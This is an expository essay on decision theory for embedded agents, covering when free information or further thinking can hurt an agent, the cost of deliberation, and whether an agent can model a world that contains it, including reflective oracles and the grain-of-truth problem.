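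In 1990, Patrick Maher showed in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* that causal decision theory may recommend against a free observation when the agent can't control her future choices, but never does when she can. In Rain, an agent who could commit in advance to taking the white box would assign looking a value of $1, the same as not looking. An agent who can't commit avoids the window only because she expects that after looking she will act on credences that she now thinks are a bad guide.

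In Middle Knowledge, another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if she had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. A bystander who saw where the dollar went hands the agent a note naming one of the boxes by its colour. She is 90% confident that the note is correct. If she reads it, she will take the box it names and can expect $0.90. If she doesn't read it, she will take the box the psychologist predicted and can expect $1.

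Schwarz again assumes causal decision theory. If the agent has no idea which box she will pick, her credence that the dollar is in the black box is 0.5, and likewise for the white box. The right side of Good's inequality is the value of the best single act, so on that measure choosing now is worth $0.50. But the agent expects $1 from choosing now, because her choice will match the psychologist's prediction even though she can't say in advance what it will be. If she had to settle her whole plan beforehand, she should read the note according to causal decision theory, since "read it and take the box it names" is worth $0.90 and "leave it and take the black box" is worth only $0.50. This fits Maher's result, but the plan is worth ten cents less than she expects from choosing now.

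All three cases depend on prediction, and they are failures of separation because somebody has studied the agent and arranged the environment accordingly. Among people, information can backfire without a demon. If a card player's opponents see her peek at their hands, they may refuse to bet against her. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that people can end up worse off because of how others respond when someone acquires information.

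*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes an alternative to both evidential and causal decision theory, treats information as something an agent can always decline to use. In Newcomb Revelation, a player who would take only the blue box even after seeing inside it could safely look. The demon would probably have predicted her choice, so her expected value would still be £950,000. The drawback is that when she sees the million, she must leave a visible £1,000 behind, and one time in twenty she must knowingly take only an empty box.

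### Not knowing what one has learned

Ahmed and Salow's main counterexample, adapted from Timothy Williamson, uses an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, which we can number from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is pointing only to within one position. If it points at 53, her evidence is that it points at 52, 53 or 54. The example involves no prediction and no spoilt pleasures.

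She can buy either of two bets, or neither. ODD costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the hand is on an odd number, and EVEN does the same for even numbers. Without looking, she has a credence of one half in "odd" and one half in "even", so she buys neither bet, since each loses 10 cents on average. Suppose she looks and the hand is on 53. Two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so her credence in "even" rises to about 0.67 and she buys EVEN, which loses. If the hand is on an even number, she buys ODD, which also loses. She can work out beforehand that she will lose 60 cents if she looks, wherever the hand is.

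This argument needs only ordinary expected utility, and evidential and causal decision theorists get the same numbers. The possible pieces of evidence overlap, which violates the premise about partitions. For example, "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" are both true when the hand is on 52.

The overlap matters because the agent doesn't know what her evidence is. If she knew it was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was on 53, the only position that produces this evidence. Imprecision alone would do no harm. Suppose she instead reads a dial that shows the true position or one of its two neighbours, each with probability one third. She knows what the dial showed, and the possible readings form a partition. A reading of 52 leaves 51, 52 and 53 equally likely, so she buys ODD and wins two times out of three, for an average profit of nearly 7 cents.

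In the clock example, the agent is therefore still separate from her environment, at least in the sense that matters in Newcomb's problem. The position of the hand doesn't depend on anything about her, and the bets pay in money, not in states of mind. She also draws every consequence of what she knows. But she couldn't be AIXI, because AIXI's percepts arrive as definite symbols on a tape. The usual model of a separate agent assumes both that observations reach the agent through a fixed channel and that the agent knows which observation it has received.

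Many people will reply that we can always tell what our evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to refute this, but they think it is far from obvious, and that a principle that was supposed to be obvious, "look before you leap, if looking is free", shouldn't depend on it. A related objection is that nobody can act on evidence without knowing what it is. Ahmed and Salow respond with an example from the ancient philosopher Chrysippus, in which a dog finds no scent on two of three paths and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief about the quarry, though it presumably has no beliefs about its beliefs.

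The agent might still notice which bet she feels inclined to buy, and buy the other one. Ahmed and Salow block this with a variant in which she sees the hand for slightly longer when it is on an odd number. She can then identify odd positions exactly, but she can't tell that she has had the extra time. If the hand is on an odd number, she becomes certain of "odd", and if it is on an even number, her credence in "odd" is still 0.67. She buys ODD either way, so she learns nothing from her inclination. She wins 40 cents half the time and loses 60 cents the other half, an average loss of 10 cents.

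The strongest objection is that a glance may leave her more confident of the middle position than of its neighbours. If she gives 0.8 to the true position and 0.1 to each neighbour, she makes the right bet and the problem disappears. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but point out that a suitable price for the bets exists whenever each neighbour gets more than 0.25. Someone who repeatedly guesses the position at a glance, and is right one time in three but never off by more than one, would have good reason for credences like that.

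Some failures of this type are easier to fix. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, and the agent has equal credence in each. A bet gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, so she turns it down. She can first ask the owner about the colour, and he will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. If she updates only on his words, her credence in teal rises to one half whatever he says, and she accepts a bet that she was right to reject. But if she knows how he chooses his answers and takes that into account, she can infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre, and asking becomes worthwhile.

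The theorem does not require a partition. John Geanakoplos proved in 1989 that it still holds if three conditions are met: the agent's evidence is always true; whenever two possible pieces of evidence overlap, one entails the other; and in every world that her evidence leaves open, she would have evidence at least as strong. Someone who learns that there is a fire when the alarm sounds, but infers nothing from its silence, meets these conditions, so she has no reason to disconnect the alarm. The clock example fails the second and third conditions.

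### Expecting to update and choose badly

An agent may also refuse information because it doesn't trust what it will do afterwards. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in her brain to make her update on the opposite of whatever she observes. He also imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act.

Logical omniscience is part of this premise too, since an agent that is sure to update well must see what each observation implies. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the button in the digit game pays on even or odd digits. If Alexei learns how the coin fell, he will press only when he would win £10. He expects that to happen half the time, so the information is worth £5 to him. It is worth nothing to the ordinary player, who still can't tell what pressing would do.

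"Choosing well" in the proof means maximising expected utility, and some people think that other ways of choosing are rational. The best-known example is due to the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and a player has to make two separate choices:

| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: gamble | 0 | $5 million | 0 |
| First choice: safer option | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
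| Second choice: gamble | 0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people take the gamble in the first choice and the certain million in the second. No one who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer both, because the two choices differ only in what they pay for numbers above 11, and for those numbers both options within each choice pay the same. Suppose a player with these preferences can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, her pick makes no difference. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so in at least one of them she will be willing to take the option she now rejects. In that choice, looking can only make her worse off by her present preferences.

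Bradley and Steele consider agents whose beliefs are too vague to be represented by a single probability. Two urns hold ten marbles each, and ten of the twenty marbles are black, but the agent doesn't know how these are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 otherwise. The agent's credence in black is exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected utility of 1. If she learns which urn was chosen, her credence in black spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1. An agent who judges each act by its lowest possible expected utility would then refuse the bet, so she would pay anything up to 1 not to find out. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires her to.

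### Making an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a weaker principle, Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational agent makes her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely, without having to learn the answer. Someone betting on a coin, for instance, could program a computer to bet on heads if it rains tomorrow and on tails if it doesn't.

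With two possible bets and two possible answers, there are four programs. Two of them place the same bet whatever the weather, so the larger menu contains everything on the original one. Adding to a menu can't make its best item worse. This argument assumes that the agent's preferences form a consistent ranking, but not that she maximises expected utility.

Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two further assumptions. The first is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question, and the second is that choosing after learning the answer has the same result as choosing the best program in advance. The clock example violates the first assumption. A machine that could read the hand exactly would buy the winning bet and make 40 cents every time, but an agent who only glances at the clock can't do the same. Allais's player violates the second. She would program a computer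 to take the certain million whatever the number, but if she learned that the number was 11 or lower, she might take the gamble.

Ahmed and Salow make a good case that Conditionality survives both examples, but neither example involves a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose that in Middle Knowledge a machine can read the note and take a box according to any program the agent chooses. Causal decision theory tells her to program it to take the box named in the note, which is worth $0.90, whereas she would have expected $1 without the machine. The larger menu includes "take the black box whatever the note says", but she can't tell whether that is the choice the psychologist predicted. When the environment depends on how an agent would choose from a smaller menu, she can do worse by choosing from a larger one.

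## The value of thinking

A bookmaker offers the ordinary player a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the quintillionth decimal digit of π is even. Her credence in "even" is 0.5, so buying the ticket has an expected value of −10 cents. Declining has a value of 0, so she declines.

She could also work out the digit before deciding. If it is even, she will buy the ticket and make 40 cents, and if it is odd, she will decline. Working it out first is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20 cents, so she should do it only if it costs her less than that. This 20 cents is the *value of computation*, which is how much her expected utility rises if she can think further before she chooses, without observing anything new.

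Thinking has zero value for Alexei. He already knows the digit, so a calculation could never change his choice, and any resources he spent on it would be wasted. A theory that describes only agents like Alexei therefore gives no guidance on how long to think.

Less thorough thinking can also be worth something. Suppose the player has a quick program that gives the right parity 80% of the time, whether the answer is even or odd. If the program prints "even", her credence rises to 0.8, and she buys the ticket with an expected profit of 20 cents. This happens half the time, so running the program is worth 10 cents. A program that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because "even" would raise her credence only to 0.6, at which the ticket is worth what it costs.

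### Computation as an act

In 1971, I. J. Good distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I, the usual standard, ignores the cost of thinking. Type II is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Under type I, the player should act on the true digit whatever it costs to find, whereas under type II she should calculate it only if she can do so for less than 20 cents. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, show that a program that is right in principle may be of little use. Their example is a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

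In *Selecting Computations* (2014), Hay, Russell and colleagues trace the idea of valuing individual computations to 1968, when James Matheson adapted it from the value of information and Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea around 1990 and applied it to the board game Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs that computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops computing and takes the action that looks best.

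Hay and colleagues turn this into a sequential decision problem. At each step, the agent either runs a computation at a fixed cost *c* or stops and acts. The state *s* is the list of results it has so far. If the agent follows a policy π for choosing computations, its expected utility is

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[-cN+\max_i \mu_i(S_N)\;\middle|\;S_0=s\right].$$

Here *N* is the number of computations the agent runs before it stops, *S_N* is the list of results it has by then, and *μᵢ(S_N)* is the expected utility of action *i* given those results. If the player works out the digit in one computation, *N* is 1 and the maximum is 40 cents or 0 with equal probability, so the formula gives 20 − *c*.

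To use the formula, an agent must already have a joint probability distribution over the utilities of its actions and the results of every available computation. It must also know how much utility it would lose by computing. The player meets these conditions, since she gives each parity a credence of 0.5 and knows how the ticket's value depends on the answer. The theory doesn't explain where such probabilities come from, though the prices of a logical inductor are one possible source.

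Choosing what to compute is much like choosing which of Alexei's buttons to try, except that Alexei loses a reward when he presses a bad button, whereas simulating a bad move in a board game takes no more computation than simulating a good one. From 2006, some Go programs chose their simulations with rules designed for the button problem. Hay and colleagues point out that these rules lead programs to simulate poor-looking moves too rarely and provide no way of deciding when to stop. In their tests, rules designed for choosing computations did better, both on single decisions and in Go.

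The value of thinking about one option can also depend on the other options available. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent chooses among a gamble equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a safer option equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a fallback whose value it knows. It can find out the value of the gamble or the safer option before choosing, but each examination reduces its payoff by 0.2. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent should examine the gamble first, which gives an expected net value of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the safer option. If the fallback is worth 1, it should examine the safer option first, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with the gamble.

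Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each step costs the player a cent, she should therefore take at most 20 steps on average, though she may need many more on a particular occasion. Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers these two rates equally likely. Every simulated success of the second action doubles the odds that it is the better one, and every failure halves them. If each simulation costs little enough, the agent should continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. The two numbers may stay close for a long time, so the agent can spend more on the decision than the decision was worth, even if it follows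 the best policy.

A simpler policy is to consider only the next computation and stop if it isn't worth its cost. Hay and colleagues call this *myopic* and prove that whenever it continues, the best policy does too. But it often stops too soon. Suppose the player's calculation has two stages that cost 5 cents each, and the first reveals nothing about the parity. The first stage alone is worth nothing, so the myopic policy never starts, even though completing both stages would bring her 20 cents at a total cost of 10 cents.

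### Deciding how long to think

Savage asked in 1967 whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox". There is at least a threat of an infinite regress, because deciding how long to think also takes thought:

1. The player can buy the ticket or decline it. At a credence of 0.5, she declines.
2. She can also calculate the digit first. She doesn't know whether this will cost 5 cents or 45, and thinks each equally likely. The average is 25 cents, which is more than the 20 cents she would gain, so she still declines.
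3. For 1 cent, she can time a shorter calculation and learn the cost of the full one. If it is 5 cents, she will go ahead, for an expected net gain of 15 cents, and if it is 45, she will decline. Timing is worth 0.5 × 15 − 1 = 6.5 cents, so now she shouldn't decline straight away.
4. There may be several ways to time the calculation, and choosing among them takes thought as well.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, sets out the same hierarchy for someone deciding how much to save for retirement. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) states the problem in symbols. An agent that lacks the resources to maximise the utility *U*(π) of its policy might instead maximise *U*(π) − *C*(π), where *C*(π) is a penalty for the resources used to evaluate the policy. But solving the new problem also takes resources, and the formula leaves these out.

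This can take more computation than solving the original problem. Suppose an agent must choose between an action with a 50% chance of success and one whose chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by a hundredth of the value of success, a bound proved by Hay and colleagues implies that the agent should never run more than 22. But to work out the best policy exactly, it may have to consider all 276 combinations of successes and failures that could arise in up to 22 simulations.

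Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, takes up the regress as a problem for economists. If people choose their actions imperfectly because choosing well is hard, it seems inconsistent to assume that they choose their methods of deciding perfectly. Lipman starts with a set of actions and represents the agent's uncertainty about them by a set of states, some of which may be logically inconsistent. He then adds every procedure the agent could use to reduce this uncertainty, then the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. The regress ends if the process reaches a set of options *O* that another round leaves unchanged:

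$$O = D(U(O)),$$

where *U* gives the agent's uncertainty about a set of options and *D* gives the options it has for resolving that uncertainty.

Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is generally not enough. Once all these levels are in place, the agent can now plan to run a computation about level 1, then one about level 2, and so on without end. This plan belongs to none of the earlier levels, so the process has to continue beyond them, into what mathematicians call the transfinite. Lipman proves that the process eventually stops if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can draw on.

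At that point, the model includes every way the agent could think further and all its uncertainty about each. The agent can then only choose the option it perceives as best, and Lipman argues that "optimal" need not mean more than this. The agent's perceptions may still be badly wrong.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it wouldn't help the player decide what to do. The economist, not the agent, builds the levels, and the proof shows that a suitable set of options exists but doesn't construct it. Lipman also takes the agent's initial perceptions as given, though they can depend on how somebody presents the problem. Given a list of 45,000 strategies, a person will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but might not if the better one is in the 20,000th row. Even in the completed model, no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure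 itself.

A more practical answer is to stop at a fixed rule. Jon Elster argued in 1983 that at some level people should stop deliberating and settle for something good enough, an approach Herbert Simon had called *satisficing*. Thorstad objects that nothing guarantees that an agent who stops will do well enough. Satisficing also requires further choices, such as how high to set the standard and in what order to examine the options.

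Thorstad instead treats the levels as separate questions, each with its own best answer. The best answer at a high level may be to do nothing, because twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worthwhile. A person can therefore make a good decision about how to think and a bad one about what to do. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents. On Thorstad's view, somebody who bets on 10 cents has bet irrationally, even if trusting quick answers to such questions is a sensible policy.

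Russell and Subramanian choose among whole programs rather than individual deliberations. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program its hardware could run would do better in its environment. Such a program might calculate digits up to the ten-thousandth and decline bets on any later ones, without considering whether this is a good rule. This answer is the most useful for somebody building an agent, because the designer can work out a rule once and the agent can use it for thousands of decisions. But the designer still has to do the thinking, and needs to know what sort of decisions the agent will face.

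### Does Good's theorem cover reasoning?

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, argues that Good's theorem gives people a reason to think, even though Hacking's axioms allow the player to split her credence evenly between "even" and "odd" without doing so. Hacking had noticed this in 1967. The proof doesn't depend on whether an agent rules out a world by looking or by thinking, so Pettigrew applies it to all the worlds a person hasn't yet ruled out, including logically impossible ones. The possible results of a piece of reasoning then take the place of observations in Good's inequality. The reasoning is worth the difference between the two sides, and a person should do it whenever it costs less than that. For the player's ticket, the difference is 20 cents.

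Pettigrew has also described a logic student, Jonas, who doesn't know whether "if *p*, then if *q* then *p*" is true in all four rows of its truth table. There are 16 ways to fill in the final column, and he thinks them equally likely, so his credence that the formula is a tautology is 1/16. Each row he works out and finds to be true doubles his credence, which reaches 1 after the fourth.

Suppose Jonas can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the formula is a tautology. He has a 1/16 chance of making a 40-cent profit, so completing the table is worth 2.5 cents. He can stop as soon as a row comes out false, so he expects to fill in 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = 1.875 rows. He should therefore start if he values the effort of filling in a row at less than about 1.3 cents. Under the myopic policy he would never start, because he won't buy the ticket until he has finished all four rows.

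Pettigrew uses the costs of thinking to explain why only some logical ignorance seems irrational. A logic teacher who has derived one of De Morgan's laws a hundred times has no excuse for doubting it, but a student who has just learned about truth tables might have one. This explanation avoids drawing a line between obvious and subtle truths. But the player still has to estimate the cost and the gain, which can itself take a lot of thought.

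Reasoning and observation also compete for the same attention. In another of Pettigrew's examples, adapted from Jane Friedman, a glazier is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building for a lucrative bid when she overhears that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west. She has seen on a map that Park Avenue is parallel to Madison, so she could work out which way it runs, but she would lose count. If she overhears somebody describing the symptoms of a stroke, however, she should stop counting and think about what the symptoms mean. Pettigrew's approach values looking and thinking on a single scale, so she can compare them.

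The theorem needs an adjustment for people who have no credences about how two claims are connected. Suppose the player has a credence of 0.5 that the digit is even and 0.5 that a certain program prints 0, but no credence that both are true. Her credences fit a distribution on which the program prints 0 exactly when the digit is even, so running it first would be worth 20 cents. They also fit a distribution on which the two are unrelated, so running it would be worth nothing. Good's inequality holds on each distribution, but Pettigrew requires her to reason only if the gain exceeds the cost on all of them. She may therefore decline to run the program if it costs anything.

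If reasoning took no time or other resources, the theorem would imply that an agent should do all the reasoning that could affect its choices. Pettigrew adds a version in which accuracy replaces money, and concludes that such an agent should be logically omniscient. It needn't know every empirical fact, because making observations would still take resources. This is a better defence of logical omniscience as an ideal than the Dutch book argument, but it applies only to agents who can reason without using time or other resources.

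The theorem needs the same premises when it is applied to reasoning, and they can fail in the same ways. Working out the villain of a crime novel from the clues spoils it as thoroughly as reading a plot summary. In Rain, if the predictor had filled the boxes according to whether she expected the agent to do a sum, the agent would have the same reason not to do the sum as she had in the original case not to look out of the window.

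### Acting on one's own reasoning

An agent that chooses its computations treats its own reasoning much as Alexei treats his game. It selects a computation, uses resources to run it and receives a result, as he presses a button and sees what appears on the screen. Russell and Subramanian describe such an agent as two machines, an object-level machine that carries out the computations and a meta-level machine that controls the object-level one.

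The meta-level machine is still assumed to be separate from the machine it controls, and its best policy is still defined without counting the effort needed to find it. The player may therefore not know the digit, but she still counts as logically omniscient about whether to calculate it. Asking how she could work out whether to calculate it restarts the regress.

She also needs some beliefs about herself, such as how fast she calculates and how often she makes mistakes. These form a simple self-model, which Alexei doesn't have. The doctor's warning about the drug, for example, should make her value a long calculation less.

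*Learning to select computations* assumes that computations have no effects outside the agent and directly affect its reward only through a penalty for performing them. This keeps thinking separate from the environment, but real thinking takes time and energy, and other people can sometimes observe it. A poker player who thinks for a long time before calling a bet may show her opponents that she found the decision difficult, which they can use against her in the next round.

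## Whether an agent can model a world that contains it

Alexei knows how every game would respond to every sequence of button presses, and he is not part of any of them. Two arguments suggest that Emmy, who is part of her world, could never know as much about it. One is that she is too small to hold a model of it, and the other is that her world can react to her predictions.

### The size argument

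The size argument has three premises:

1. To know everything an environment would do, an agent must store a model of it in full detail.
2. An embedded agent is part of its environment, so the model has to include the agent, and therefore the model itself.
3. A part of a finite world is smaller than the whole, so it can't store all of the world's details.

Demski and Garrabrant put the conclusion as "An agent can't fit inside its own head."

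A counting argument supports the third premise. Suppose a world consists of 100 switches, each on or off, and 40 of them make up the agent. The agent can be in about a trillion different states, but the other 60 switches can be in about a million times as many, so the agent can't have a separate state for each arrangement of those switches. An agent made of 60 switches could keep a full record of the other 40, but it wouldn't have enough states to record all 100.

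The first premise is much weaker, because a short rule can determine a vast amount of detail. In John Conway's Game of Life, the world is an endless grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses Life as an example of a world that could contain an agent, because a suitable pattern of cells can run any computer program. A machine made of cells could easily store the two rules. If the grid started from a simple pattern, the machine could store that too, and would then hold a complete description of everything that will ever happen on the grid, including its own behaviour.

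The second premise seems to require a model that contains a model of itself, which contains another, and so on without end. But a text can describe itself completely without such a series:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it in full. The phrase in quotation marks describes the first half of the text, and the first half explains how to produce the second. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that any program can obtain its own source code in a similar way, a technique programmers call quining.

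Emmy could therefore hold a true and complete hypothesis about her world if its laws and starting state have a short enough description. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, and observe that an agent smaller than the world might know its true laws and starting state but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Emmy would then satisfy realisability without being logically omniscient, like the ordinary player who knows the definition of π but not its quintillionth digit.

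An agent can't simulate the whole of its own world in detail ahead of time. Suppose a machine built on the grid of Conway's Game of Life simulates every cell, including its own, to predict the grid a million steps later. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation can't finish before the grid reaches that state. The machine may still be able to answer particular questions early. An isolated glider, a pattern of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after a million steps it will have moved 250,000 cells. But no shortcut works for every pattern. Because Life can run any program, a method that predicted the eventual fate of every pattern could also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

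### Predictions that make themselves false

The second argument applies even to an agent with a larger memory or a faster processor. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map, and whatever route it shows, they will build a different one. The sentence "This sentence is not true" causes the same kind of trouble, since it is true if and only if it is false.

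The diagonal argument requires a definite prediction that reaches the world in time for the world to respond by making it false. It applies even when only one thing in the world can change. Suppose a lamp goes on if the predictor announces "off" and stays off if the predictor announces "on". Even a predictor with unlimited computing power will get this lamp wrong every time. If the predictor instead keeps its prediction secret until the lamp has settled, the argument no longer applies.

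The predictor knows the lamp's complete input-output behaviour, which is only two lines long, and still makes a mistake. If the two announcements were buttons on Alexei's controller, he would find the lamp an easy game, because he would only need to know what each button does. The diagonal argument therefore shows that an agent can't correctly announce an outcome when the announcement itself causes the opposite outcome. It leaves open whether an agent can know everything an environment would do in response to its actions. The limitation is more serious for Emmy than for Alexei, because her announcements are events in the world she is trying to describe.

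The two-button machine that defeated every computable player of computable games ran a copy of the player's program. This gave it access to the player's reasoning without relying on the buttons, so it didn't need to be given a prediction.

The agent can also be the thing predicted. Demski and Garrabrant consider someone who resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells her she will do. No predictor can tell her its prediction and be accurate. If she instead did whatever the predictor said she would do, several predictions would be accurate, and the predictor could control her by choosing which one to announce.

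Predicting with probabilities solves part of the problem. Suppose the predictor announces a probability *p* that the lamp will go on, and the lamp responds by going on with probability 1 − *p*. An announcement of 0.5 is then correct. For any lamp whose probability of going on varies continuously with *p*, at least one announcement is correct. But no announcement is correct for a lamp that goes on exactly when *p* is below 0.5, because the lamp is certain to go on if *p* is below 0.5 and certain to stay off otherwise. Logical inductors avoid a similar difficulty because their traders must respond continuously to prices, but a lamp or a road builder need not respond continuously to a prediction.

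### A grain of truth

Two agents that try to predict each other can fall into an infinite regress. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player predicts the other perfectly and plays the best reply. If the second player is going to show heads, the first shows heads too. But the second foresees this and shows tails, so the first should show tails, and so on. If each player is a program that predicts the other by running it, neither program ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same regress with *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned from what the opponent would expect him to think.

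Realisability can contradict the assumption that agents choose well in games where they model one another, whereas for a single agent it is usually consistent, even if unrealistic.

Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability to the policies the other players actually follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game have such beliefs, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy. Such beliefs are hard to find because each player follows a best response to its own beliefs, so the set of policies it considers must include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

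*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of policies that meets this condition for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The set also includes a policy that never defects first. A player who believes the opponent is following one of these policies does best to cooperate until a defection looks too likely and then defect forever, which is also a policy in the set.

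Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property. The best response might now be to defect once and then offer to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no policy in the enlarged set does this. The set of all possible policies does not work either, because it is too large for every policy to have a positive probability. The set of computable policies is small enough, but best responses to beliefs about it are generally not computable.

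The usual remedy in game theory is to have both players of matching pennies show heads half the time. Neither player can then gain by changing policy, so the contradiction disappears. Demski and Garrabrant object that this assumes the players already know what the world is like, and doesn't explain how players who started out uncertain could learn it.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way for such players to reason about one another. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle can determine whether any program halts, but not whether a machine that consults that oracle halts. A *reflective* oracle answers a different kind of question, even about machines that consult it.

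A question to the oracle names a machine *T* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *T* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. Let λ(1) and λ(0) be the probabilities that *T* outputs 1 and 0, and let *O* be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Leike and colleagues require that

$$\lambda(1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O=1,\qquad \lambda(0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O=0.$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Neither condition applies when λ(1) is exactly *p*, and this can also be the case when *T* sometimes runs forever without producing an output.

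A machine can ask the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If it always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. If it answers yes 70% of the time, the machine outputs 1 only 30% of the time, so the answer should always have been no. If it answers yes exactly half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rules then allow a random answer. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this machine's question yes or no with equal probability. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point theorem to show that answers to all possible questions can be consistent at once.

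The rules concern only the probability of each output before the oracle has answered. They don't require the oracle to predict the machine's output on any particular run, and someone who learned that the answer was "yes" would know that the machine was about to output 0.

With access to a reflective oracle, agents can have beliefs about one another that contain a grain of truth. In 2016, Leike and colleagues constructed a set of policies that contains every computable policy and also the best responses to suitable beliefs about the set. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2016 paper, write that it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing proof that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game, but not one another's policies, eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, players who care little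 about the future come to show heads about half the time without being instructed to randomise.

If the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth isn't enough, because a Bayesian player may never try the best action, as Alexei never tried button B. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response tends to 1.

Game theorists had published several proofs that such a solution was impossible. John Nachbar had shown that four conditions can't all hold in games like matching pennies. Roughly, they are that (1) the players learn to predict one another, (2) the set of policies includes simple variations, such as swapping two actions, (3) every randomising policy in the set has a deterministic counterpart there that takes only actions the randomising policy is reasonably likely to take, and (4) each player always has a nearly best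 response in the set. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the contradiction by giving up the third condition. Their set contains a policy that goes through the list of all machines, at each step doing the opposite of what the next one would probably do, or tossing a coin if both options are equally likely. Every deterministic policy in the set eventually takes an action that this policy would never take.

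Dean Foster and Peyton Young objected that a rational player of matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. Tiny random changes to the payoffs almost always break this equality, so the players stop randomising and can no longer both predict each other and play well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real-valued changes would take the game outside the set of games they consider, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the players' randomness look more like a feature of the oracle than a result of their reasoning.

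### What the oracle costs

A reflective oracle gives an agent inside the world something close to Alexei's knowledge. The agent can find out, to any accuracy, how likely each machine in its world is to produce each output, and one of those machines can be the agent itself. If a machine might never halt, the oracle supplies the missing probabilities. Alexei had to be separate from computable games because he was more powerful than any of them. Here the agent and its world can consult the same oracle, so neither is more powerful than the other. Logical omniscience about probabilities is therefore possible without separation, but only in an unusual kind of world, where machines can consult such an oracle.

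No program can compute a reflective oracle, though Leike and colleagues proved that some are limit-computable. Demski and Garrabrant consider it a major limitation that agents using such an oracle still have unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs.

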